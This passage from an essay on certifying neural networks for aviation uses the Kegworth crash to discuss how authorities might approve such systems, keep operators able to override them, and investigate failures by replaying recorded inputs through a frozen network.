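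Two people can also share a mistake. In January 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a Boeing 737 flying from London to Belfast, and the two pilots shut down the right engine. The vibration happened to lessen, which seemed to confirm their choice. The captain began to review the evidence aloud, but radio messages interrupted him. The aircraft crashed near Kegworth, and 47 people died.

The comparison therefore supports testing networks in stages, but it does not justify licensing them as pilots are licensed. Authorities accept an error rate in pilots that they would not allow in critical equipment. If a network took over a pilot's task, authorities would have to decide which standard applied. Zhao and colleagues mention being 100 times safer than the average human driver as one possible target for driving.

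### Three needs

The demand for transparency combines three needs that arise at different times. An authority needs evidence before it approves a system, an operator needs to stay in control during use, and after an accident, investigators need to find out what happened. Methods other than transparency can meet all three needs to some extent, but not equally well.

Exhaustive checks can replace an understanding of the network before approval if the network has few enough inputs. Tests can replace it if the permitted failure rate is high enough to measure, and so can a conventional monitor that has its own reliable information. None of these options is available for a network that must recognise objects from images almost without fail and has no independent check.

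Controlling a system in use depends much less on understanding the network's internal workings. A pilot needs to know what mode the system is in, whether it is working, what it does not take into account and how to override it. Rudin observes that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and that many judges may not know this. Her solution is a transparent model, but a sentence in the instructions would also tell them. Similarly, a pilot who knows that a runway warning system relies only on camera images can give more weight to a controller's message about a truck hidden in mist.

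*White paper* holds that operators must be able to intervene, override or abort quickly enough to make a difference, and that designers must provide for this in the system's architecture, displays and monitoring. It also notes that safety engineers have traditionally made systems stop when conditions go beyond what developers tested. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its designers need a simpler way to keep it flying. If only the network can detect a hazard, an operator who overrides it is guessing, however clear the controls are.

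Investigators learn a lot by asking people what they were thinking. After the Kegworth accident, the captain explained that smoke in the cockpit had made him suspect the right engine, because of his understanding of the aircraft's air conditioning. His explanation pointed investigators to a gap in training as well as to the design of the engine instruments. Investigators cannot interview a network, and even if a model can generate a description of its reasoning, that description may not match its calculation.

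But investigators can repeat an event exactly with a frozen network, which they cannot do with a pilot. They need the recorded inputs, the right version of the model and hardware that does the arithmetic in the same way. A colour camera taking ten images a second at 512 by 512 pixels produces about 28 gigabytes an hour before compression, which an aircraft could store.

If the runway system had missed a truck, investigators could add a flashing beacon to the recorded images and run the network again. If it detected the truck, they would know that the missing beacon had contributed to the failure. They could test the effect of the truck's colour, the lighting and the background in the same way. Such experiments can establish what would have prevented one accident, and nobody has to interpret the network's activations. But before letting the system back into service, the authority would also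 want to know that the network has no other dangerous weakness, which these experiments cannot establish.
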